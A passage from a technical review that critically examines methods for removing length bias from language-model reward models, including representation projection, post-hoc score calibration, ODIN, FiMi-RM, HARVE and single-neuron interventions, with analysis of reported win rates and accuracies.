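A win rate of 51.5% could therefore mean that the picks differed on every prompt and the new ones were barely better, or that they differed on 10% of the prompts and the new ones won 65% of those comparisons. Fein and colleagues don't report how often the picks changed.

Using the standard error that AlpacaEval reports, Fein and colleagues mark all four gains as significant at the 0.1% level, and AllenAI-Llama-8B's loss as significant too. That standard error may be too small. Skywork-Llama-8B's gain of 1.48 points reaches the 0.1% level only if the standard error is below about 0.45 points. If the picks differed on all 512 prompts and the judge gave a clear verdict every time, the standard error would be about 2.2 points. Ties and verdicts close to 50% reduce it. But the length-controlled win rate averages the regression's predictions instead of the judge's verdicts,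 and the predictions vary much less from prompt to prompt. If AlpacaEval's standard error reflects only the variation in these predictions, it leaves out the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients, and the evidence for the smaller gains is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest.

A higher win rate also doesn't show what else changed in the selected responses. Lamparth and colleagues point out that length-controlled AlpacaEval estimates quality but doesn't measure other features, such as how confident the responses sound or how readily they agree with the user. They count the projection as an improvement for four of the five reward models in this experiment and a failure for one.

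### Why AllenAI-Llama-8B picked worse responses

On AllenAI-Llama-8B, the projection removed more than four fifths of the correlation between reward and length, a larger share than for any of the Skywork models. Yet the responses chosen with the corrected rewards won only 46.23% of the time.

The projection probably changed the length of AllenAI-Llama-8B's picks only slightly. Suppose that reward and length follow a joint normal distribution among the responses to a prompt, with correlation $\rho$. The best of 64 responses has a reward about 2.34 standard deviations above average, so its expected length is $2.34\rho$ standard deviations above average. AllenAI-Llama-8B's picks would then be 0.14 standard deviations shorter than average before the projection and 0.03 shorter afterwards, a shift of about 0.12 toward longer responses. The same calculation for DeBERTa gives a shift of 0.38 toward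 shorter responses.

AllenAI-Llama-8B therefore lost almost as much as DeBERTa gained, although the length of its picks changed less than a third as much. The projection must have changed something else about its picks, unless its reward depends on length in a way the correlation misses, for instance only among the very longest responses.

This is plausible because the AlpacaEval probe doesn't control for quality. AllenAI-Llama-8B's slight preference for shorter responses may have come from penalizing rambling, in which case the projection removed a justified penalty on the long responses. The RewardBench 2 results fit this explanation, since AllenAI-Llama-8B also lost the most accuracy of the four newer models there, with a different probe.

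The length adjustment could also produce this result even if quality did not change. The correlation with length fell for the four models with gains, so their corrected picks were probably shorter. It rose for AllenAI-Llama-8B, so that model's corrected picks were probably longer. If the regression adjusts too far in favor of shorter responses, these changes in length would produce four gains and one loss.

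The truncated GPT-4 responses show that the regression can give short responses too much credit, but they were an extreme case. Under ordinary conditions, Dubois and colleagues prompted six models to be detailed or concise, and each still had a higher length-controlled win rate when detailed. That makes an excessive adjustment less likely here, though their systems competed against GPT-4 Turbo and not against other responses selected from the same pool.

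Win rates without length control would help to decide between these explanations. If AllenAI-Llama-8B's corrected picks also lost before the length adjustment, the projection made them worse. If they won before the adjustment, their loss after it would depend on how the regression separates length from quality. Fein and colleagues report neither these win rates nor the average length of the picks.

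Whatever the explanation, the result shows that a near-zero correlation does not establish that a correction helped. A developer who monitored only the correlation would have kept the projection for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

### Why the test needed a fresh probe

Fein and colleagues did not reuse the mathematics probe on AlpacaEval, because the data used to build a probe matter for open-ended tasks. They don't report how it would have performed there, but the algebra of the projection suggests that it would have made the three Skywork models more dependent on length.

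For a linear reward head $w$, the size and sign of the correction depend on $w \cdot p$. Substituting the definition of the probe gives

$$w \cdot p = \frac{w \cdot \mu_+ - w \cdot \mu_-}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert} = \frac{\bar r_+ - \bar r_-}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert},$$

where $\bar r_+$ and $\bar r_-$ are the average rewards of the long and short answers used to build the probe. If the long answers scored higher on average, the projection lowers the reward of responses that resemble them. If the long answers scored lower, the projection raises it. The direction of the correction is therefore fixed by the construction data and stays the same on every later prompt.

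The two sets of construction data probably give opposite signs for the Skywork models. These models penalized verbose mathematics answers, so their average reward was probably lower for the long group. On AlpacaEval, their rewards rose with length, so the longest responses probably scored higher on average than the shortest. With the mathematics probe, the projection would raise the scores of long responses to everyday prompts and move already positive correlations further from zero. The Skywork models' pooled correlations on RewardBench 2 did rise slightly with that probe.

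If the signs of $w \cdot p$ are opposite, the two probes must be different vectors, but they can be close together. For example, if the reward head is at an angle of 91 degrees to one probe and 89 degrees to the other, the probes could be just 2 degrees apart, and the corrections would still go in opposite directions. When a reward head is nearly perpendicular to the length direction, small differences in the construction data can determine whether the projection rewards or penalizes long responses.

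This also limits what the AlpacaEval test can show about transfer. Fein and colleagues describe it as an out-of-distribution evaluation of probes built on mathematics, but the probes in this test came from the same benchmark as the test prompts, and the same small model wrote all the responses. The test shows that a probe carries over from 293 prompts to 512 others of the same kind, but not that one length probe works across different kinds of prompts.

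Building a new probe for each use takes little effort. The 293 prompts required 18,752 sampled responses and no quality labels. But the developer has to know which kinds of prompts the reward model will score, and a general assistant receives many kinds. A single probe built from both mathematics and everyday prompts would average effects that may have opposite signs.

### Results on school mathematics

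For the second test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 solutions to each of 1,319 GSM8K questions. Fein and colleagues built new probes from the first 512 questions and tested them on the other 807. Each reward model picked one of the 64 solutions to each question, and accuracy is the share of picks that were correct. This measure doesn't require a judge or a length adjustment.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
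|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.297 | −0.005 | 32.8% | 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | +0.030 | +0.001 | 71.5% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.022 | −0.007 | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −0.005 | −0.008 | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.024 | −0.013 | 65.8% | 65.7% |
| Mean (absolute value for correlations) | 0.076 | 0.007 | 62.1% | 62.8% |

Fein and colleagues report that the correlation moved toward zero for all five reward models, but their figures show this for only four. Skywork-Qwen-8B's correlation moved slightly away from zero, from −0.005 to −0.008, though both values are too small to matter for selection.

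The rise in mean accuracy comes entirely from DeBERTa. Its 3.6-point gain adds 0.72 points to the five-model average, which rose by 0.70 points. Of the other four models, AllenAI-Llama-8B got two fewer of the 807 questions right than before, Skywork-Llama-8B two more, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B one fewer and Skywork-Qwen-8B the same number. DeBERTa also accounts for about 85% of the fall in the mean absolute correlation.

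DeBERTa's gain amounts to 29 more correct picks. Whether this could be chance depends on how many picks changed in each direction. If 60 went from wrong to right and 31 from right to wrong, the gain would be clear evidence of an improvement, but if the counts were 150 and 121, it would not be significant at the 5% level. The gain stops being significant at about 220 total changes, and a projection that removes a correlation of nearly 0.3 could plausibly change that many picks. Fein and colleagues give no significance test for these accuracies.

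Even if the gain is real, DeBERTa may still be poor at judging mathematics. With a correlation of +0.297, it would tend to pick solutions about 0.7 standard deviations longer than average, by the same calculation as before. If the small model's long solutions are wrong more often, for instance because its reasoning strays from the problem, this preference would make DeBERTa's picks worse than random. Removing it would then bring accuracy back toward that of a random pick. Checking this would require the share of all sampled solutions that were correct, which Fein and colleagues don't report.

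For the four newer reward models, the result is mainly evidence that the projection did no harm. Their penalty on verbosity has little effect among sampled solutions, probably because these differ less in length than the deliberate rewrites did. The projection therefore had little to correct, and a developer who samples many solutions from one model may gain little from correcting these reward models on mathematics. The penalty could matter more when the candidates come from several models with different writing styles, or when some of them follow an instruction to explain every step.

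### One small generator and 64 candidates

Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote every response in both tests, including those used to build the probes. It is much weaker than the 8-billion-parameter models on which three of the reward models are based, and developers usually want to select among responses from stronger models. A stronger model would probably ramble less and refuse less often without reason, so its longest responses to a prompt might be the most useful. The long group would then have a higher average reward because its responses were better, and the projection would remove reward that they deserved. AllenAI-Llama-8B's result could also change in either direction.

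Lamparth and colleagues prove that this kind of dependence is possible in principle. In their mathematical construction, only the starting language model changes, while the reward model, the correction and the data used to audit the correction stay fixed. Depending on the starting model, optimizing against the corrected reward leads to an improvement without side effects, an improvement with a side effect on another unwanted feature, only the side effect, or a loss of quality. The outcome depends on how length correlates with quality and with other features in the starting model's responses. They recommend testing a correction with at least two language models from different families, and measuring changes in confidence and in agreement with the user as well as length. The best-of-64 tests use one language model and measure only quality and length.

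The effect of a remaining length bias also grows with the number of candidates N, but slowly if the normal approximation holds. Under that approximation, the expected length of the pick is above average by $\rho$ times the expected maximum of N standard normal values, measured in standard deviations. That maximum is about 1.77 for 16 candidates, 2.34 for 64 and 3.24 for 1,000. The correlation of +0.087 that remains in Skywork-Llama-8B would therefore make its picks 0.15, 0.20 and 0.28 standard deviations longer than average, respectively.

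Even if a reward model's scores have little correlation with length, best-of-N selection may still favor long responses when N is large, because selection then depends on a few responses with unusually high scores. The model could be neutral to length among ordinary responses but give its very highest scores to long ones, which would hardly affect the correlation over all candidates but would determine which response is selected. Testing several values of N on the same prompts would reveal this, and it would need no new probes, only more samples for the larger values.

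Best-of-64 selection is also a mild form of optimization. It can make a response at most 64 times as likely as it was in ordinary sampling. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since it can keep changing the language model's weights until responses that were once extremely rare become common. If the projection leaves some reward for length, or for a feature that accompanies length, reinforcement learning has far more opportunity to exploit it than best-of-64 selection does.

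## Correcting the score instead of the representation

A developer can also leave the hidden state unchanged, estimate how much of the final reward comes from length, and subtract that amount. The crudest version subtracts a fixed penalty per character. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) instead fitted a curve to each reward model's scores. Fein and colleagues compared this calibration with the projection in best-of-64 tests, and the projection did better on average. But their comparison changes two things at once: where the correction acts (on the score or the representation) and which data it comes from (pooled responses or responses to the same prompt).

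### Fitting reward as a function of length

Huang and colleagues treat the reward as a sum,

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(\ell),$$

where $r^*$ is the reward without the bias and $b$ depends only on the response's length $\ell$, in characters. To estimate $b$ they need a batch of scored responses but no quality labels. Their simplest estimate is the average reward of responses of similar length. For this to work, the range of lengths must be narrow enough that the bias hardly changes within it, yet wide enough to contain plenty of responses. They therefore prefer LOWESS, a standard method for drawing a smooth curve through scattered points. For a response of length $\ell_i$, it works as follows:

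1. Find the share $f$ of all responses that are closest in length, and let $d_i$ be the distance to the farthest of them.
2. Give each of these responses the weight $w_{ij} = \big(1 - (|\ell_i - \ell_j|/d_i)^3\big)^3$. A response halfway to the edge gets a weight of 0.67, and one at 90% of the distance gets 0.02.
3. Fit a straight line of reward against length with these weights. Its value at $\ell_i$ is the estimate $\hat r(\ell_i)$.
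4. Lower the weights of responses whose rewards are far from the curve, down to zero beyond six times the median deviation, and fit again. The default is three rounds.
5. Subtract the estimate, so that the corrected reward is $r - \gamma\,\hat r(\ell)$. The strength $\gamma$ is 1 for full calibration.

Calibrating 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on a single processor.

### Published gains

Across 33 reward models, calibration raised the score on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, by an average of 2.93 points. The headline gain of 3.11 points comes from a variant that first applies a fixed length penalty. The mean absolute pooled correlation between reward and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023. The fixed penalty alone reduced it to 0.209. Huang and colleagues point out that one penalty cannot suit reward models with different score scales.

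Some of the accuracy gain probably comes from the benchmark, because the correct response in RewardBench is more often the shorter one. Always choosing the shorter response gives 60% accuracy on RewardBench and 90% on its Chat Hard subset. Lowering the scores of long responses can therefore raise accuracy even if the reward model has no length bias.

A second experiment is closer to best-of-N selection. Huang and colleagues had a reward model score five responses to each of about 60,000 instructions, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. They trained language models on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which learns from preferences without a separate reinforcement learning stage. In four combinations of language model and reward model, calibration raised the length-controlled win rate by 6.8 to 9.6 points and made responses 15% to 24% shorter.

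These large gains come from choosing among responses to the same prompt. But both reward models belonged to a group of eight that showed severe length bias in earlier tests, and most of the models in the best-of-64 comparison have much weaker biases.

### When length differs between prompts

The method mainly assumes that true reward is independent of length, meaning that the expected difference in true reward between two responses to the same prompt is zero, whatever their lengths. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail, for instance if every prompt asks for the most concise answer possible. It also fails on RewardBench, where shorter responses are more often right and the best average strength was $\gamma = 1.4$ instead of 1. Two milder assumptions are that the bias changes slowly with length and that the data contain enough responses of every length.

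The independence assumption compares responses to one prompt, but the curve uses all prompts together. To see why this matters, split the true reward into $a_m$, the average for prompt $m$, and $q$, the amount by which a response is better or worse than that average. The average reward at length $\ell$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \ell] = b(\ell) + \mathbb{E}[a_m \mid \ell] + \mathbb{E}[q \mid \ell].$$

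The assumption constrains the last term but not the middle one. If prompts that call for long responses also receive higher rewards, the middle term rises with length and becomes part of the fitted curve. Subtracting the curve then penalizes the longer responses to each prompt for a reward difference that exists only between prompts.

The four-response example used earlier to separate pooled from within-prompt correlation shows the effect. Prompt A has responses of length 100 and 200 with rewards 2 and 1, and prompt B has responses of length 500 and 600 with rewards 5 and 4. A straight line fitted to all four points has a slope of $1100/170000 \approx 0.0065$ per unit of length. Subtracting this line from the rewards brings the pooled correlation to exactly zero, but it also strengthens the length penalty that already affected selection. The longer response to each prompt now scores 1.65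 points below the shorter one, compared with 1 point before the correction.

### A function of length or of an activation

For a linear reward head, the two corrections are

$$r - \gamma\,\hat r(\ell) \qquad \text{and} \qquad r - \alpha\,(w \cdot p)(p \cdot h).$$

Calibration subtracts the same amount from all responses of equal length, so it never changes how they rank against each other. Projection can change that ranking, for instance by removing credit for thoroughness along with credit for length.

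Calibration can't separate useful detail from padding when answers differ in length. It lowers a 500-word answer's score by the same amount whether the answer explains a difficult point or repeats itself. The projection could treat these answers differently if they had different coordinates along the probe, but Fein and colleagues don't test whether they do.

The calibration curve can also be nonlinear, which suits the pattern Zhao and colleagues found, where rewards rise steeply among short responses and then level off. The projection is linear in its coordinate, although that coordinate need not be a linear function of length.

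Calibration needs only scores and lengths, so a developer can apply it to a model whose weights are secret. Huang and colleagues used it on GPT-4's pairwise judgments. The projection needs access to the hidden states or the reward head.

### Results under best-of-64 selection

Fein and colleagues fitted both corrections on the same subset of AlpacaEval prompts and tested them on the rest. Calibration reduced the mean absolute pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, as it was designed to do, but it did much worse among the 64 responses to a single prompt. The win rates below are length-controlled and compare the responses each method selects with those selected by the uncorrected reward model.

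| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, uncorrected | Projection | Calibration | Win rate, projection | Win rate, calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.005 | +0.048 | 54.42% | 50.43% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.23% | 48.65% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | +0.087 | −0.065 | 51.48% | 50.07% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | +0.032 | −0.138 | 51.69% | 48.24% |
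| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | +0.041 | −0.228 | 51.76% | 51.19% |
| Mean (absolute value for correlations) | 0.103 | 0.035 | 0.116 | 51.12% | 49.71% |

Calibration lowered all five correlations and pushed three below zero, as would be expected if the pooled curve rose more steeply than reward does within prompts. The mean absolute correlation was slightly higher than with no correction. By the normal approximation used earlier, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's picks went from about 0.2 standard deviations longer than average to 0.5 shorter.

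The projection's lead in win rate depends heavily on DeBERTa. Without it, the averages are 50.3% for the projection and 49.5% for calibration, so the lead falls from 1.4 points to about 0.75. The judge also never compared the two methods' picks directly.

Calibration did better than projection in two cases. It brought Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation with length closer to zero, although it turned a preference for long responses into one for short responses. It also hurt AllenAI-Llama-8B less, with a win rate of 48.65% compared with 46.23% for projection.

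The projection's results left open whether the length adjustment in the win rate simply favours shorter picks, and AllenAI-Llama-8B's result helps answer this. Calibration probably made this model's picks shorter and the projection probably made them longer, yet both sets of picks lost to the originals. Skywork-Qwen-8B's picks probably also became shorter under calibration, and they lost too. An adjustment that favoured short responses could have affected the size of these results, but it cannot by itself explain their pattern.

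On GSM8K, calibration erred in the opposite direction.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, projection | Calibration | Accuracy, uncorrected | Projection | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | −0.005 | +0.015 | 32.8% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | +0.001 | +0.146 | 71.5% | 71.3% | 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −0.007 | +0.112 | 68.3% | 68.5% | 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −0.008 | +0.134 | 71.9% | 71.9% | 71.3% |
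| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.013 | +0.074 | 65.8% | 65.7% | 66.2% |
| Mean (absolute value for correlations) | 0.007 | 0.096 | 62.1% | 62.76% | 61.20% |

The four newer models were almost neutral to length before calibration and favoured long solutions afterwards. Differences in question difficulty are a likely cause. Hard questions need longer solutions, and the small model that wrote them probably got more of these questions wrong, so reward would fall with length across questions. Calibration would then subtract a falling curve, which raises the scores of longer solutions relative to shorter ones for every question.

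Nearly all of the 1.56-point difference in mean accuracy between the projection and calibration comes from two models. The projection improved DeBERTa while calibration did not, and calibration lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy by 3.6 points, or 29 of the 807 questions. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B got four more questions right with calibration than with the projection.

### Was the comparison fair?

Lamparth and colleagues, who discuss the same experiments, report that calibration used $f = 1/3$, three rounds of reweighting and $\gamma = 1$ for every reward model, with no tuning for individual models. This is only a mild handicap, because Huang and colleagues didn't tune for individual models either and used the same values in their larger experiments. The projection also ran at a fixed strength.

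Tuning $\gamma$ could have helped some models. A straight line through the correlations at $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$ suggests that the AlpacaEval correlation would reach zero at a $\gamma$ of roughly 0.3 for both Qwen-based models, 0.7 for Skywork-Llama-8B and 1.4 for DeBERTa. No positive value would work for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Its correlation was negative before calibration and became more negative afterward, so the pooled curve slopes the wrong way for this model.

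The strength of the correction probably matters more in reinforcement learning. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes subtracting a fitted length curve from the scores of a frozen critic, a model that rates each response, and then training a language model on the corrected scores. Responses became 35% shorter during training without the correction. With the full correction, they became 34% longer and ran into the length limit. The scores depended on length in both cases, so training could raise them by shortening responses in the first case and lengthening them in the second.

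A larger imbalance is in the data used for each correction. The AlpacaEval probe takes its long and short responses from the same prompts, so differences between prompts cancel, but the calibration curve includes those differences. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a pooled curve is a poor correction for best-of-N selection, but much weaker evidence that correcting the representation is better than correcting the score.

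Fein and colleagues also developed the projection, but they acknowledge that calibration succeeds on the pooled measure it targets. The later discussion shares three authors with their paper, so it is not an independent replication.

### Fitting the curve within prompts

A fairer rival would estimate the slope from differences among responses to the same prompt:

$$g = \frac{\sum_{m,i} (\ell_{mi} - \bar\ell_m)(r_{mi} - \bar r_m)}{\sum_{m,i} (\ell_{mi} - \bar\ell_m)^2}, \qquad r'_{mi} = r_{mi} - g\,\ell_{mi}.$$

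Here $\bar\ell_m$ and $\bar r_m$ are the average length and reward for prompt $m$. Any constant added to all of a prompt's rewards drops out. In the four-response example, $g = -100/10000 = -0.01$, so the correction adds 1 point to the longer response to each prompt, which exactly cancels the penalty.

Similar corrections already exist. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) normalizes reward and length for each prompt, fits one line across all prompts and subtracts the length term. It uses this correction only to evaluate trained language models. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting results for a prompt-centred correction, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards does not affect it.

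A within-prompt fit would probably close most of the gap in within-prompt correlation, since it targets that correlation directly and the test prompts resemble the fitting prompts. It is much less certain to close the gap in win rate. Under calibration, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the strongest correlation of any model and still won 51.19% of the time. Under the projection, AllenAI-Llama-8B had almost no correlation and clearly lost. A within-prompt fit would push AllenAI-Llama-8B toward longer responses, as the projection did, and might hurt its win rate similarly. Fein and colleagues don't report testing this version.

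Fitting a separate line for each prompt would go further, but 64 candidates are too few for a reliable estimate. When the true correlation is near zero, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.125, which is larger than most of the correlations at issue. Separate fits would also remove any justified relation between length and quality within each prompt.

### Remedies that require training

Two other methods build the correction into the reward model's weights. *ODIN* (2024) trains a reward model with two heads, one for length and one for quality, and uses only the quality head as the reward. This gave a better trade-off between score and verbosity in reinforcement learning with both PPO and ReMax. However, ODIN requires preference data and a new training run, and a similar two-output method lowered accuracy on WebGPT when Bu and colleagues tried it. Zhao and colleagues found that ODIN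 mainly shifted preferences toward medium-length responses and did little to favour short ones.

Their own method, FiMi-RM, is closer to score calibration. It trains an ordinary reward model, fits a small additional model to the curve of reward against length, and then trains the reward model further to remove the fitted relation. In best-of-N selection, this raised win rates by 2 to 4 points over the uncorrected reward model. The selected responses were about 15% shorter when Qwen2.5-7B generated the candidates and about 30% shorter with Gemma-2-9B. Like ODIN, FiMi-RM suits a developer who is training a reward model anyway, whereas calibration and the projection can correct one that someone else has released.

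## Editing the reward head along several directions, or single neurons

Two other methods correct a trained reward model by editing its internals. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) removes several directions from the reward head at once, one for each type of flaw that the reward model tends to reward. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) fixes the activations of individual neurons that track length and other surface features. Neither method has been shown to reduce reliance on length as clearly as the projection did for DeBERTa, but *HARVE* provides evidence about what a length direction contains besides length, and the neuron study provides evidence about where in the network length information is located.

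### Flawed answers of equal length

Liu, Bo and colleagues assembled RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 response pairs, to test HARVE. Each pair has a good response and a flawed one that sounds about as good. Of these, 784 pairs cover law, policy or compliance. Two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good responses, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each good response to add one flaw while keeping its length and structure. The flaws include citing invented cases, omitting one element of a legal test, and deleting justified hedges such as "likely". Three law students then reviewed the pairs. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an existing benchmark, and their flawed responses are polished but contain errors or answer the wrong question.

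Eight reward models preferred the good response in only 67.5% to 84.1% of the legal test pairs. A preference for length can explain few of these mistakes, because the flawed response in the legal pairs has on average 1.01 times as many words as the good one. GRM-Llama-3B preferred the good response in 21% of the pairs with deleted hedges. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the only one of the eight that Fein and colleagues also tested, preferred it in 34% of the pairs with invented cases.

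### How HARVE builds and removes a subspace

HARVE works as follows:

1. On the training pairs, find the three or four legal flaws that the reward model handles worst.
2. For each of these flaws $k$, keep only the set $F_k$ of "fooled" pairs, in which the flawed response scores higher than the good one.
3. Average the shift in the final hidden state from the good response $h_i^g$ to the flawed one $h_i^f$, and scale it to length one:

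$$\tilde v_k = \frac{1}{|F_k|}\sum_{i \in F_k}\big(h_i^f - h_i^g\big), \qquad v_k = \frac{\tilde v_k}{\lVert \tilde v_k \rVert}.$$

4. Find perpendicular unit vectors that span all the $v_k$, place them in the columns of a matrix $U$, and subtract that part of the reward head:

$$w' = w - \alpha\, U U^{\top} w.$$

With one direction, this becomes $w - \alpha(w \cdot v)v$, the same edit to the head as the length projection. With several, HARVE finds the perpendicular vectors by singular value decomposition, while Fein and colleagues use the Gram-Schmidt procedure. Both procedures remove the same space. HARVE differs in how it selects its pairs and how strongly it edits.

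For a linear head, $w \cdot \tilde v_k$ is the average reward of the flawed responses minus that of the good ones. This difference is always positive on fooled pairs, so removing $v_k$ alone always lowers the reward of flawed responses relative to good ones on average. A direction computed from all the pairs doesn't guarantee this, because if the reward model usually prefers the good responses, removing that direction would remove part of the correct preference.

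Liu, Bo and colleagues found that the cosine between the reward head and the flaw direction averaged −0.05 when the direction was computed from all pairs and +0.24 when it was computed from fooled pairs only. They conclude that fooled pairs better isolate what the reward model rewards by mistake. But selecting the pairs by their scores guarantees a positive cosine, even if the reward model was fooled in each pair for an unrelated reason. Comparing the accuracy of edits built from all pairs and from fooled pairs would be a better test. The directions from fooled pairs may also be noisy, since each was computed from nine pairs on average and sometimes only three.

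As with the length projection, an edit of strength $\alpha$ multiplies the average lead of the flawed responses on the fooled training pairs by $1-\alpha$. Liu, Bo and colleagues chose strengths between 1.10 and 2.50, which reverse the lead, so the edited head penalizes the shift instead of ignoring it. For example, an average lead of 2 points becomes a deficit of 0.2 points at 1.10, 0.5 at 1.25 and 3 at 2.50. A penalty makes sense for invented citations, which no reader wants, but the same strengths would overcorrect if applied to a length direction.

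### Gains and losses on eight reward models

The figures below are the percentages of pairs in which the reward model preferred the good response, before and after the edit.

| Reward model | α | Targeted flaws | Other flaws | RM-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.25 | 53.2 → 85.5 | 73.1 → 77.5 | 56.9 → 62.0 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 1.10 | 58.9 → 78.9 | 74.2 → 75.4 | 59.6 → 59.5 |
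| GRM-Llama-3B | 1.25 | 46.5 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 84.4 | 53.0 → 56.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3B | 1.25 | 75.1 → 92.4 | 85.5 → 86.5 | 69.4 → 70.9 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 2.50 | 67.9 → 90.3 | 72.3 → 76.5 | 44.4 → 65.1 |
| FsfairX-8B | 1.75 | 57.5 → 87.0 | 75.7 → 76.6 | 50.5 → 54.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1.10 | 65.9 → 84.4 | 91.2 → 89.6 | 54.7 → 61.2 |
| InternLM2-20B | 1.60 | 73.2 → 88.4 | 82.8 → 80.9 | 62.7 → 63.8 |

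Liu, Bo and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 points on targeted flaws, 13.7 more than the stronger of two fine-tuning baselines, and an average gain of 2.4 points on RM-Bench Hard. Their published results average out higher, with a gain of 24.0 points on targeted flaws, 16.6 more than the baseline, and 5.3 points on RM-Bench Hard. They also write that accuracy on other flaws rose for all eight models, but in their results it fell for three, by 0.4 to 1.9 points. These discrepancies don't put the large gain on targeted flaws in doubt, since every model improved by at least 15 points on them.

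HARVE's lead over fine-tuning is less informative. The fine-tuning baselines trained small adapters on 628 or 942 pairs, only 157 of them from RewardHackBench, and froze the reward head, which is the only part HARVE edits. A longer or differently designed training run might have done better.

Accuracy fell on some tasks. On RM-Bench Hard, GRM-Llama-3B fell from 36.2% to 28.9% in mathematics, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B from 44.2% to 37.1% in code, and InternLM2-1.8B from 24.3% to 19.9% in chat. Four of the eight models also lost accuracy on RewardHackBench's category for polished responses with errors, two of them by almost 5 points. This category is the closest to a test of presentation bias.

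RM-Bench Hard pairs a correct response with a more elaborate incorrect one, so a preference for length does the most harm there. Some models improved greatly in chat, with RM-Mistral-7B rising from 16.5% to 53.8% and GRM-Llama-3B from 31.8% to 64.3%. These models probably reward elaboration less after the edit. But a reward model that always preferred the plainer response would score 100% on this condition, so the gains don't show whether the edit corrected the bias or overcorrected it. Checking this requires results from the Easy condition, where the correct response is the more elaborate one, and Liu, Bo and colleagues report none. They also considered RM-Bench performance when choosing $\alpha$, so the benchmark is not a fully independent check.

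### Length or presentation?

Liu, Bo and colleagues also checked whether their flaw directions were just length directions. They took good responses to questions outside the targeted categories and subtracted the average hidden state of the shortest quarter from that of the longest quarter. The difference is in effect a length probe, but they call it a style direction because longer responses also tend to differ in elaboration, vocabulary and confidence. The direction may also reflect differences in topic, because the method doesn't compare responses to the same question.

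The flaw directions had an average cosine of 0.40 with this length probe, while unrelated directions in such large spaces would have a cosine close to zero. For GRM-Llama-3B, deleting hedges from legal answers changed their length by at most five tokens in 17 of the 20 training pairs, yet the resulting direction had a cosine of 0.59 with the probe. Making a legal answer sound more certain therefore moved the hidden state in a similar direction to making it longer.

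For length projection, this is concrete evidence that a length probe can pick up confidence as well as length.

Liu, Bo and colleagues conclude that the style direction captures elaboration rather than literal length. They cite an average correlation of 0.20 between the shift along this direction and the difference in token count. This is weak evidence because they designed most pairs to have nearly equal lengths, so the difference varied too little to test the relationship well. The correlations were 0.60 and 0.74 where the flawed responses cited invented cases and were 36 to 44 tokens longer. They ranged from −0.13 to 0.55 where the flawed responses added irrelevant citations and were 28 to 43 tokens longer. The direction clearly contains more than length, but these data can't show how much of it is length.

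Removing directions separately gives better evidence about what the flaws depend on:

| Direction removed | Average change on targeted flaws |
|---|---|
| Style direction only | −0.8 points |
| Part of each flaw direction perpendicular to style | +5.3 points |
| Full flaw directions | +16.7 points |

A length projection would therefore do little to fix these flaws, as expected for pairs of similar length. Results also varied widely between models around the average. Removing the style direction improved GRM-Llama-3B by 8.6 points but worsened InternLM2-1.8B by 15.4, so the direction must have carried useful information in that model.

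The full edit raised accuracy more than the two partial edits combined, and Liu, Bo and colleagues take this as a sign that the features interact. A simpler explanation is that accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, not on the margin. Suppose a flawed response gains 6 points from style and 4 from the rest of the flaw direction, while the good response gains 3 for being correct. Removing the style part leaves the flawed response 1 point ahead, and removing the other part leaves it 3 points ahead. The good response wins only when both are removed, even though the contributions add without interacting.

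### Fixing the activations of single neurons

Shinoda and colleagues developed CIRM (Causal Intervention for Reward Models), which targets five surface features: length in characters, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They ran 500 examples from RewardBench through a reward model and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token. For each feature, they calculated the Spearman correlation between each neuron's activation and the feature's value, then selected the $k$ neurons with the highest correlations and the $k$ with the lowest. When scoring a new response, the method replaces each selected neuron's activation with its median over the 500 examples.

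The idea is to ask how two responses would compare if they did not differ in these features. If $m(x)$ stands for the selected activations and $m^*$ for their medians, the usual comparison is

$$r(x_1, m(x_1)) - r(x_2, m(x_2)),$$

and the corrected one is

$$r(x_1, m^*) - r(x_2, m^*).$$

In causal analysis, this is a controlled direct effect, the effect of changing the response while holding an intermediate variable fixed. With a linear head, setting the coordinate along a probe to any constant gives the same ranking, because the constant shifts every score equally. The value matters more for neurons in earlier layers, because they feed into nonlinear calculations that an unusual value could disrupt. Shinoda and colleagues tried setting neurons to their medians, setting them to zero, and copying activations from one response to the other, and medians worked best.

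Finding the neurons requires no human labels, since a program can count characters or exclamation marks, but choosing how many to edit requires preference labels. Shinoda and colleagues searched over seven values of $k$ for each of the five features, trying 100 of the 16,807 combinations on the same 500 examples. For GRM-Gemma-2B, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, the selected combination edited 5,000 neurons from each end of the length ranking, and the neurons edited for all five features made up 1.7% of the model's neurons. For FsfairX, it edited 500 from each end for length and 0.085% of all neurons in total.

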